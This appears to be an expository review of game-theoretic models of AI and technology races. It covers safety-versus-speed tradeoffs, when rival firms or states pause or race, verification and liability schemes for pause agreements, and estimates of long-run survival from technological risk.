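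They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing key results. By 1942 the American and British governments could see roughly what building a bomb would take, and the Americans spent heavily to build one first. The example fits, but the United States also entered the war in that period. Greater hostility towards Germany would have had the same effect in the model, so the case can't show whether knowledge or hostility mattered more.

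Decisiveness also changes what happens when states learn each other's capabilities. If they discover that they are far apart, the risk falls, because the state behind has little to gain from recklessness and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. The risk rises if they find that they are nearly level, because both then slash safety to get ahead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the 2016 paper that states are safest when they know nothing, and that public capabilities can be more dangerous than private ones when hostility is high. But they correct its account of races in which luck matters, where they find that public capabilities can be safer. In their main example, with *e* = 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, this is true whenever *m* is below about 6. Two states that know they are evenly matched have the most to gain from cutting corners in a decisive race, so they are the quickest to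 stop as luck matters more, while a state that knows only its own capability has less reason to adjust.

Above 6, public capabilities are riskier in that example, though not necessarily by much. For a perfectly decisive race with the same values, the 2016 formulas give a risk of about 49.5 per cent in both cases. Neither model therefore gives much support to a blanket policy of secrecy or openness, unless someone can first estimate how decisive the race is.

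Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests during the race, each state's precautions protect it less, because the danger also depends on its rival's precautions. In the two-team example in which neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, giving the loser's safety the same weight as the winner's lowers each team's safety from 0.5 to 0.25.

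### When a laggard gambles

In these models a state chooses its level of safety once, but in *Safety Not Guaranteed* it can also wait. Two states advance by chance through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period a state may hold back, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states, until a state reaches the third level and can deploy without risk. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1, and a rival's victory lowers the loser's payoff by *e*.

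A simplified calculation shows why a state that is behind might deploy a technology now rather than wait. Suppose it is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 19 per cent chance of winning, an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 70 per cent chance of losing. If a disaster has a harm of 1 and losing has a harm of *e*, the expected harm is 0.11 + 0.70*e* if the state deploys and *e* if it waits, so it deploys when *e* is above 0.37. If it were further behind and its cruder technology had only a 4 per cent chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, it would deploy only when *e* was above 0.73.

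The full model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* gives the same pattern. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard's technology is too weak to win, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the laggard is reasonably capable, it deploys before it has learned how to do so safely. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

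A close race can therefore be more or less dangerous than an uneven one, depending on what the laggard was doing before it caught up. If it was holding off on deployment, catching up raises the risk because both states start to deploy. But if it was already taking the risk of deploying, catching up lowers the risk because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one of the paper's examples, this reduces the chance of a disaster from each attempt from 11 to 1 per cent.

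This differs from the 2016 model with public capabilities, in which a wider gap between teams always makes the winner safer, because a team that is far behind cannot win without taking more risk than winning is worth. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, such a team can win by deploying while the leader is still learning. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a crude early version of the technology could be enough to win.

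Safety research can backfire in this model. With hostility at 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent the laggard waits, and above 20 per cent the leader does too. An improvement that cut the risk per attempt from 21 to 16 per cent could raise the overall chance of a disaster, because both states would start using a technology they had been avoiding. Further improvements would lower the overall chance again. The problem is smaller between bitter enemies, who are more likely to be using the dangerous version already.

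When its model has several equilibria, *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports the one with the lowest risk, so the risk could be higher if real states fail to coordinate on it. The model also treats the pace of research as fixed, so a state cannot catch up by spending more.

### How many firms, and with what resources

A team in the 2016 model can never prefer that nobody had finished the race, because the worst outcome is worth 0 and any chance of success is worth more than that. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) allows for a race that every participant regrets. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. If there are more than a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected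 value even for the firms racing to build it.

Rivals race anyway because a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part, as Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works. Suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner, everyone loses 100 in a catastrophe, and the chance of one is 15 per cent whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.85 × 10 − 15 = −6.5. A firm with an even chance of winning can expect −10.75, but one that drops out while its rival carries on can expect −15. In this adoption trap, both firms race even though they know exactly how bad the technology is and would prefer that nobody raced.

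In their model, as in the 2016 one, a race among more firms is riskier. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. Contrary to the usual conclusion about limits on computing power and other resources, a cap on computing power could therefore do harm in a concentrated industry. A firm that can credibly commit to working more slowly may benefit, since its rivals respond by slowing down too.

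Competition can speed up deployment or delay it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that firms may wait to learn from a rival's experience. Which effect is stronger depends partly on how much a firm gains by being first.

### Imitation and the value of speed

All these models assume that rivals calculate their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that practices spread if they do well, as in evolution. Each team either follows safety procedures or skips them, and skipping them makes a team faster but exposes it to a disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) restates the main result for a short race with a very large prize. If reckless teams are *v* times as fast as safe ones, and the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/*v* and 1 − 1/(3*v*), recklessness spreads even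 though everyone would do better if all teams were safe.

When reckless teams move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, that range runs from 33 to 78 per cent. Suppose a reckless team has a 60 per cent chance of losing the prize, and count only the prize. Two safe teams share it and get 0.5 each. A reckless team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize 1.5 times as fast but keeps it only 40 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.6 and the safe team gets nothing. Two reckless teams average 0.3 each. In an evenly mixed population, reckless teams average 0.45 and safe teams 0.25, so teams copy the reckless ones until all are reckless and average 0.3, less than the 0.5 they would get if all were safe.

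Below 33 per cent, recklessness is also better for the group in the model, because the prize comes sooner. This reverses the conclusion of the 2016 model, in which speed had no value to the group. In a long race, encouraging teams to move faster can even be right, since they may otherwise stay cautious when the risk is low. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) adds that punishing every unsafe team regardless of circumstances can suppress useful innovation and lower welfare.

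The 33 per cent boundary holds only if a disaster destroys only the reckless team's own winnings. Few people would accept a one-in-three chance of losing civilization to get a product sooner. The case for light regulation therefore applies to races where the damage stays with the firm that took the risk, and weakens as more of the harm falls on others.

### What rivals cannot do if they choose only once

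In the 2016 model, a team cannot see a rival cut its safety and respond before the race ends. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams lowering their safety little by little in response to each other, but they calculate only the level at which the cuts stop. If teams could respond during the race, they might never start cutting. In the two-team example, the first team to cut its safety, from 1 to 0.82, raised its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.54. If its rival matched the cut at once, each team's expected payoff would be 0.41, so neither would want to cut first.

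*Safety Not Guaranteed* covers many periods, but its states base each decision only on how much they both know at the time. A state cannot make its restraint conditional on its rival's, or punish the rival for earlier recklessness. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a longer relationship in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing, although when the prize for technological leadership is high, its success depends on how far the laggard is behind. Other models let rivals pause and resume as they watch each other's progress, which makes restraint possible even without a formal pact.

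## Models in which rivals can pause

Three recent models of AI races disagree about whether a worse disaster gives rivals a stronger reason to hold back. In one, the size of the disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy. In the other two, a large enough danger makes it rational to hold back, although an actor may still need to expect its rival to do the same.

### When the size of the disaster cancels out

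*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two rivals who could each deploy AGI. Whoever deploys first pays a cost *I*. With probability *π*, the system is safe and the first deployer wins a prize *V*. Otherwise, it causes a catastrophe in which each rival loses *D*. In a winner-takes-all race, the leader's expected payoff is *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the follower's is −(1 − *π*)*D*.

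Each rival deploys if it would rather lead than follow. The payoffs from leading and following include the same expected loss from catastrophe, so the loss cancels, and leading is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose a system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy. The leader wins a prize of 25 if the system is safe, and each rival loses 100 if it causes a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and the follower's is −20. Both would rather lead, even though the leader expects a loss. If each rival lost 200 in a catastrophe, the expected payoffs would be −30 and −40, and leading would still be better by 10.

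Tan calls the range of prizes at which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In the example, they deploy for any prize above 12.5, but the leader breaks even only at 37.5. If a catastrophe caused a loss of 200, the leader would break even at 62.5, so the region would be twice as wide. The worse catastrophe would make some deployments no longer worth the risk, and the rivals would go ahead with them anyway, but it would not bring deployment forward.

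A worse catastrophe does bring deployment forward if each rival trusts its own safety work more than the other's. If each thinks the other's system has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, the expected loss from following is 30 instead of 20, and the advantage of leading doubles from 10 to 20. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 200, the advantage would be 30. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. Both rivals can have it at once, although at most one can be right that its own safety work is better.

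The cancellation depends on what the other side does if a rival waits. Tan compares leading only with following, and treats the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". But if neither rival deployed, each would get 0, which is better than the −10 from deploying. If a rival thinks the other will deploy with probability *q* when it waits, its average payoff from waiting is −20*q*, so deploying is better only if *q* is above 50 per cent. That threshold rises to 75 per cent if the loss from a catastrophe is 200, and to 95 per cent if it is 1,000. A worse catastrophe can therefore deter a rival who has some doubt about whether the other will deploy. In this example the suicide region is an assurance game, and Tan's result describes what happens once neither side expects the other to wait.

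### Four possible worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue that it can be in a state's own interest to have a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every economically relevant field. In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if a racing state wins and zero if a pausing state wins. A safe win is worth 1 and, in a winner-takes-all race, a safe loss is worth 0. Each state loses *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be greater than 1.

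In the paper's first example, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. If *C* is 3, the state's expected payoffs are as follows.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| **State races** | 0.327 | −0.025 |

The state does better to pause if its rival pauses, and to race if its rival races. Roussel and colleagues call this assurance game the world of "trust". By their formulas, two equally capable states are in this world when *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 they are in "preemption", where racing is better whatever the rival does, and above 8.9 they are in "safe harmony", where pausing is better either way.

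The remaining world, "subversion", arises only when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses whatever the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. At the same *C*, two equally capable states would be in the world of trust.

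A less valuable victory makes pausing easier. If a safe loss were worth half as much as a safe win, the two thresholds for equally capable states would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.3 and 3.9. Greater uncertainty also makes pausing easier. Roussel and colleagues describe this uncertainty as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formula, however, one state always wins and uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict, so it works like a less decisive race in the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

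In this model, "pausing" is also closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium. If both states pause, each still has an even chance of winning, the winner's system is perfectly safe, and the delay carries no penalty.

Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite opinion polls, open letters from experts and the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from AI. This is good evidence that the concern has spread, but it does not show that any government considers a catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good.

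### Racing and pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which can change its speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability grows at the speed it chooses. Safety advances at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1, which neither firm controls. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm's technology is at or below the safety level. Above that level, disaster arrives at a hazard rate that may be constant or may rise with the gap between capability and safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

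A firm's profit rises by *a* for each unit of capability it adds and falls by *b* for each unit its rival adds, with *a* greater than *b*. If both race, each adds one unit per period, so each firm's profit grows by *a* − *b* per period.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always develops at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firms' positions:

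- If the firms are tied below the safety level, they race up to it and then advance together at speed *g*.
- If they are tied above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless the wait would be too long, in which case they race.
- If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader chooses the best time, if any, to slow down and let it.

A strategy is an equilibrium here only if neither firm could gain by abandoning it at any position, even one they would never reach. Economists call this a Markov perfect equilibrium because the strategies depend only on the current capabilities and safety level.

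### A constant hazard

Suppose the hazard rate is a constant *λ* whenever technology is ahead of safety. Two firms start tied at the safety level and discount future profits at a rate *r*. If they pace, they face no risk and their profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*), so each firm is worth 1/[*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)] times its current profit. If they race, profits grow at *a* − *b*, but the hazard works like additional discounting, and each firm is worth 1/[*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *λ*] times its current profit. Pacing is at least as good as racing when

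*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

With *a* − *b* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoff hazard is 0.10 per period, which is about a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster in each period. At that hazard, if *r* is 0.25, each firm is worth 6.67 times its current profit under either strategy. At a hazard of 0.15, each firm is still worth 6.67 times its current profit under pacing, but only 5 times under racing.

This inequality describes a joint preference, or what the pair would choose if both had to do the same thing. Whether each firm would keep to a strategy on its own is a separate question, with a separate condition for each strategy:

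- The pacing strategy is an equilibrium when *λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).
- The racing strategy is an equilibrium when *λ* ≤ (1 − *g*)*a*.

Pacing can last under the same condition that makes both firms prefer it to racing. If both prefer racing, pacing cannot last, because a firm that races from a tie can guarantee itself at least what it would get if both raced. If both prefer pacing, a firm that speeds up only starts the race it wanted to avoid, because its rival chases it at full speed.

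The racing condition contains only *a*. A leader that slows from 1 to *g* against a rival that always races gives up (1 − *g*)*a* of profit growth to avoid the hazard. When both firms slow down, each recovers (1 − *g*)*b* because its rival advances more slowly, so each loses less profit growth than it would by slowing alone.

If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.3, these conditions produce three regions.

| Hazard per period | Which strategies are equilibria |
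|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Racing only |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.25 | Pacing only |

In the middle region, a leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do later. Suppose the hazard is 0.15 and the leader is at the safety level, half a unit ahead. If it slows to the safe speed, its rival catches up after one period. Slowing is worth 5.8 times the leader's current profit if the rival then paces too, but only 4.6 times if both race from then on. Racing immediately is worth 5 times current profit, so the leader slows down only if it expects the rival to do the same after catching up. If the hazard were 0.30, a temporary slowdown would be worth slightly more than racing (2.98 against 2.86) even if the rival never slowed, so racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

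Even at hazards above 0.25, two exactly tied firms could still keep racing. If one slows while the other races, the racing firm immediately takes the lead, and the risk is as high as before. Racing fails the test at high hazards only because the test includes positions in which one firm is ahead. In another version of the model, where a strategy only has to be the best choice from the starting position, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every hazard.

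Pacing also has to begin before technology gets too far ahead of safety, because capability above the safety level remains dangerous during a pause. At a hazard of 0.15, two tied firms would wait for safety to catch up only if that took no more than about 1.3 periods, and at 0.30 they would wait up to 2.8 periods. If safety were further behind, they would race, even in the region where only pacing is an equilibrium.

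Faster safety progress favours pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the two cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.125, because racing is only slightly faster than the safe speed. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a small improvement in safety could tempt states to deploy a technology they had been avoiding. When the hazard rises with the gap, Fudenberg and Koh replace *λ* with an "effective hazard", the constant rate at which racing from the safety level would have the same value as it does under the rising hazard. The effective hazard is higher for more patient firms, because they give more weight to the greater danger later in the race.

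The firms care only about their own profits, so what suits them may be too dangerous for everyone else. If their strategies can depend on the whole history of the race, they can sometimes both earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. The example with a hazard of 0.15 meets the condition for this.

### Hidden capabilities

So far each firm has seen its rival's progress immediately. In the version with hidden capabilities, a firm deploys each advance after a lag, and its rival learns of the advance only when the firm deploys it. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of 1 − *g* for each period of the lag. Its rival starts to race when it finds out, but the first firm keeps its lead.

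At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth 6.67, while secretly racing is worth 5.7 with a lag of one period and 7.1 with a lag of three. The longest lag at which pacing can last depends on the hazard.

| Hazard per period | Longest lag, in periods |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.12 | 0.9 |
| 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 0.20 | 5.9 |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

A pause can survive longer secrecy when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats has more to lose from the race that follows. Firms can also benefit from giving up their own secrecy. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator from an organization such as METR, which tests AI systems, could work inside each firm and report progress before deployment, so that rivals learn of it sooner. This version of the model assumes that undeployed systems create no risk, so it leaves out accidents and thefts inside a laboratory.

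### Where the disagreement comes from

The three models make different assumptions about how far an actor's restraint lowers the risk it faces. In Tan's model restraint does not lower the risk, because the rival deploys an equally dangerous system at the same moment. If the rival instead deployed later, after more research had made its system 90 per cent safe, the expected loss from waiting in the earlier example would be 10, the same as from leading. If the loss from a catastrophe were 200, the expected loss would be 20 from waiting and 30 from leading, so the actor would wait. Tan assumes that safety improves with time, but compares leading and following at the same date.

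In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while an equally capable rival races lowers the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 12 per cent, because it still has an 18 per cent chance of winning safely. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, the risk would be 15 per cent whether the state paused or raced. The catastrophe term *C* would then cancel out of the comparison, as in Tan's model, and racing against a racing rival would be better than pausing by 0.425 however large *C* was. Safe harmony would disappear, although two states that trusted each other could still pause together.

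In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is ahead can lower the risk on its own by holding back, at least until its rival catches up, while a tied firm can lower it only if its rival responds. In all of the models, therefore, an actor gains no safety by holding back if its rival is certain to impose the same risk at the same time. The models differ in how often actors are in that position.

Lowering the risk may not be enough to persuade rivals to pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a pause between two countries. If one country holds back while the other advances, the chance of catastrophe falls from 40 to 20 per cent. But each still prefers to race, because the one that holds back loses its share of control over the technology.

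Gan also simulates how a pause affects the total risk. After a 24-month mutual pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if the first country to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from both programmes, perhaps through defensive measures. If the other country's programme continues to completion, the chance is 79 per cent. These figures are not forecasts, but they show how much the total risk depends on whether the first country's caution also prevents an accident in the other's programme.

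### Which situations fit each model

Tan's model applies to the last step of a race, when both rivals have a working system, neither can stop the other, and coming second is worth almost nothing. Bostrom's version of the first nuclear test is similar in one respect, since the danger did not depend on whose bomb it was.

Tan thinks the model also applies to autonomous weapons, weapons in space and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The model fits these cases less well, because each actor's activity usually adds to the risk instead of replacing a rival's activity. If a laboratory declines to make a virus more transmissible, there are fewer chances for an accident, unless another laboratory does the experiment instead. The winner also seldom takes the whole prize.

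The model by Roussel and colleagues better describes governments choosing a national policy before either has a usable system. It requires that a careful programme could still win and that the race ends with the first success, but Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might go on to build its own system.

Fudenberg and Koh's model suits companies that earn money throughout the race, release products regularly and can resume work after a pause. They think it may also apply to the United States and China. The model assumes a safety level that both firms can see and match, whereas real developers may disagree about how much capability is safe. It also has only two firms, and a third that ignored the arrangement could push technology past the safety level by itself.

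The ability to resume matters. In a companion paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and that the danger comes only from further development. Suppose the hazard is 0.05 times the leading capability, with the same *a* and *b* as before. The firms would jointly prefer to stop at a capability of 4, where the hazard equals *a* − *b*. But if one firm stopped there, the other would gain by continuing to 10, where the hazard equals *a*. So neither stops at 4, and both continue until at least one reaches 10 or disaster strikes. If a firm could restart, it could threaten to race again, which might hold its rival back much sooner.

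### What follows for transparency

Transparency can reveal how advanced a rival is or whether it has broken an agreement, and the two kinds of information have different effects. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, quick detection of a broken agreement always makes pacing easier to sustain. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about who is ahead to make a mutual pause more stable. An evaluator who reports a firm's internal progress reveals both how advanced the firm is and whether it has broken the agreement.

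Tan expects verification to help early in a race, because a leader that knows its rival is far behind can take its time. Near the end, verification could cause a "breakout", in which a follower that sees it is about to lose deploys an unsafe system first. Tan would therefore combine verification with sharing the prize. In the earlier example, promising the follower 40 per cent of the prize would raise the lowest prize at which anyone deploys from 12.5 to 62.5.

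*Racing to Ruin* gives another reason for caution. Each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, and a firm loses less by waiting for that confirmation when detection is faster. If the firms trust each other moderately, a modest improvement in detection can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop immediately, although a larger improvement restores it.

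Imperfect monitoring can be enough to deter cheating. In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 1.0 if its rival catches it and the race resumes. A 32 per cent chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat, because the average payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

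Detection also has to become faster as a pause continues, because growing computing power lets a country that resumes in secret advance more quickly. In Gan's simulation, the time a follower needs to catch a paused leader falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. After about 19 months, adequate monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay that point to about 32 months.

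### Liability as a deterrent

Liability prevents the cancellation in Tan's model because only the leader pays it. Suppose the leader in the earlier example has a 20 per cent chance of building an unsafe system and must pay a penalty if it does. A penalty of 100, the same as one rival's loss from a catastrophe, raises the lowest prize at which anyone deploys from 12.5 to 37.5, which is enough to eliminate the suicide region as Tan first defines it. Tan recommends a penalty of twice that loss, which raises the lowest prize to 62.5, where it covers both rivals' expected losses. The penalty would have to be larger if people outside the race would also suffer.

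Nobody could collect a penalty after human extinction. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit the money in advance and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster follows. In Tan's formula, by contrast, the leader pays only if the system is unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect as a penalty of 200 that had a one-in-five chance of being due.

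Even the smaller deposit would be impossible to raise if *D* were the cost of a global catastrophe. Tan accepts this and thinks liability would work best against severe but survivable disasters, where a partial deposit would still discourage some deployments. A developer that expected to dominate the world might forfeit the money. Liability also requires an authority with power over both rivals. If only one of them has to pay, it may hold back while the other deploys an equally dangerous system.

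### When trust is enough

In Fudenberg and Koh's example, at a hazard of 0.05, each firm prefers to race whatever it expects the other to do, so trust cannot sustain pacing. At a hazard of 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so trust can decide the outcome. In *Racing to Ruin*, trust means a firm's belief that its rival is rational rather than a type that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium leads to disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

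Claims that a race is inevitable can therefore help to bring it about. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports another writer's related argument that talk of a race creates international mistrust and undermines cooperation. The paper also considers deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage a rival's project if the rival gets too far ahead. Deterrence could slow both sides even if they have little trust in each other, but an attack on a data centre might lead to nuclear escalation.

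Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster, or "warning shot", would slow the race, because *D* still cancels out when rivals raise their estimate of it. If each rival believed that its own system was safer, the warning could speed the race up. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a warning that raised *C* from 1 to 3 would move two equally capable states from preemption to trust. Mutual restraint would become stable, but mutual racing would be stable too, so each state would still need a reason to expect restraint from the other.

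## Long-run models and estimates of survival

A race over one technology eventually ends, but people keep inventing, and each new technology may bring another chance of disaster. If each invention drawn from Bostrom's urn independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a black ball, the chance of surviving 1,000 inventions is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. For 5,000 inventions it is below 1 per cent.

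That calculation assumes a constant risk. If accumulating protective technologies halved the risk per invention after every thousand inventions, the second thousand would add half as much danger as the first, the third a quarter as much, and so on. The chance of surviving all future invention would then be about 14 per cent rather than zero.

It also assumes that the draws are independent, although they may share an unknown risk. Suppose there is an even chance that the urn has no black balls and an even chance that 0.2 per cent of its balls are black. The risk on the first draw is still 0.1 per cent on average, but the chance of surviving 1,000 draws is 57 per cent, and it never falls below 50 per cent however many balls people draw.

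### The evidence from past survival

With these two possible urns, a run of safe draws is evidence that the urn is harmless. The harmless urn always produces 1,000 safe draws, while the dangerous one does so only 14 per cent of the time. After 1,000 safe draws, someone who initially thought the two equally likely would therefore be about 88 per cent confident that the urn was harmless.

The same record is less reassuring to someone who starts with no idea of the risk. If every risk per invention from 0 to 100 per cent seemed equally likely at first, 1,000 safe draws would reduce the estimated risk from the next draw to 1 in 1,002, but the chance of surviving another 1,000 would be only 50 per cent.

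The record is short for the most dangerous technologies. Two superpowers have had nuclear weapons since 1949. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe had been 10 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would have been about 0.03 per cent, so a risk that high is hard to believe. But the chance would have been 46 per cent at a yearly risk of 1 per cent and 93 per cent at 0.1 per cent, so the record is little help in distinguishing a risk of 0.1 per cent from none. Near misses provide some further evidence. Bostrom notes that newly opened archives have revealed several Cold War incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war, though scholars dispute how close.

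The risk of human extinction is even harder to estimate from the historical record, because nobody would be left to examine it. Every observer therefore sees a record without extinction, whether the world is safe or dangerous. Some people conclude that the record provides no evidence about how likely extinction is.

The usual reply is that the existence of an observer is itself evidence. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him has good reason to suspect that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. If only one civilization exists, it was more likely to survive if the urn was harmless, so the 88 per cent figure still holds.

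The dispute is harder to settle if there are a great many civilizations. Suppose they all face the same kind of urn, but nobody knows which kind. Some would survive 1,000 draws even if the urn were dangerous. Under a rule philosophers call self-sampling, a person reasons as if chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. If that group includes only people who live after 1,000 draws, they all see a clean record with either urn, so the record is not evidence for either. Under a rival rule, self-indication, a person reasons as if chosen from everyone who might have existed. The harmless urn leaves about seven times as many survivors, so the probability that the urn is harmless rises to 88 per cent again. Critics object that self-indication gives more weight to any theory that predicts more observers, which can make a crowded universe seem almost certain before anyone has made astronomical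 observations.

The two rules agree if half of the civilizations have harmless urns and half have dangerous ones, since most survivors would then have harmless ones. Selection also matters much less for disasters short of extinction. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, and the other 85 per cent could record what had happened. The fact that technology has not caused such a disaster is therefore fairly ordinary evidence.

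Other species can provide evidence about natural risks, since people could have found that mammals usually die out quickly. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that the natural risk of human extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. The estimate is based on the survival of other mammals and the long record of natural catastrophes. It puts no upper bound on the risk from technology, because no other mammal has built technologies such as nuclear weapons.

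### The arithmetic of a few attackers

When a technology would let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction, its risk can be estimated as the expected number of successful attacks, *N* × *m* × *s*, where *N* is the number of people able to use it, *m* is the share of them who want to, and *s* is each one's chance of success. If 10 million people could use the technology, one in a million of them wanted to, and each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of success, the expected number would be 1. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent.

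Halving any of the three quantities halves the expected number, but the effect on the chance of disaster depends on how large that number was.

| Expected successes | Chance of at least one | Chance after halving *N*, *m* or *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 63% | 39% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | 99.3% |

The attempts might not be independent, however. Bostrom expects that one attack would give other people the idea, so *m* could rise after the first success.

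Bostrom expects little from halving the apocalyptic residual because nobody knows how many successful attackers it would take to cause devastation. In his example, one attacker might be able to kill one million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. In a world of eight billion, the 1.2 billion deaths that count as devastation would then take 1,200, 120, 12, two or one successful attackers. If 8,000 attackers succeeded, devastation would follow in all five cases, even if their number were halved. If 2,000 succeeded, halving their number would prevent devastation only in the case where each kills one million.

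Restricting access can have a much larger effect. If only 10,000 specialists, instead of 10 million people, could use the technology in the first example, the expected number of successes would fall from 1 to 0.001.

### Risks that last and risks that pass

A nuclear arsenal is dangerous for as long as it exists, and a vulnerability can close when someone invents a defence. The urn metaphor leaves out both because it represents each invention as a single moment of danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use "state risk" for a risk that depends on the current level of technology, and "transition risk" for one that comes from developing something new, such as an experiment that might go wrong.

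Faster progress can lower the total state risk because people spend less time at each dangerous level. Suppose the yearly risk is now 0.1 per cent and will become negligible after another 200 years of progress at today's pace. The chance of getting there without a catastrophe is 82 per cent. At twice the pace, people would face the danger for only 100 years, and their chance would be 90 per cent. If progress stopped, they would face it for ever, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

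The argument still works if progress makes the world more dangerous at first. If the yearly risk were 0.1 per cent for a century and 0.3 per cent for the next, the chance of survival would be 67 per cent at today's pace and 82 per cent at twice that pace. People would reach the worse period sooner, but they would have to go through it at either pace.

If the risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any pace of technological progress. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress can then shorten civilization's expected life. For instance, a world that stopped advancing at a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent could expect to last 10,000 years, while one that moved on to a constant 0.1 per cent could expect to last 1,000. Anyone who cares mainly about the next few thousand years, and not about whether a catastrophe ever happens, would have reason to stop.

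### Why a richer world might be safer

Long-run survival therefore depends on whether the risk will fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people have more reason to reduce it as they get richer, because extra consumption becomes less valuable to them while their lives become more valuable. Earlier models by the economist Charles Jones (2016) and by Aschenbrenner (2020) had a similar result, which *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes as a pivot to safety.

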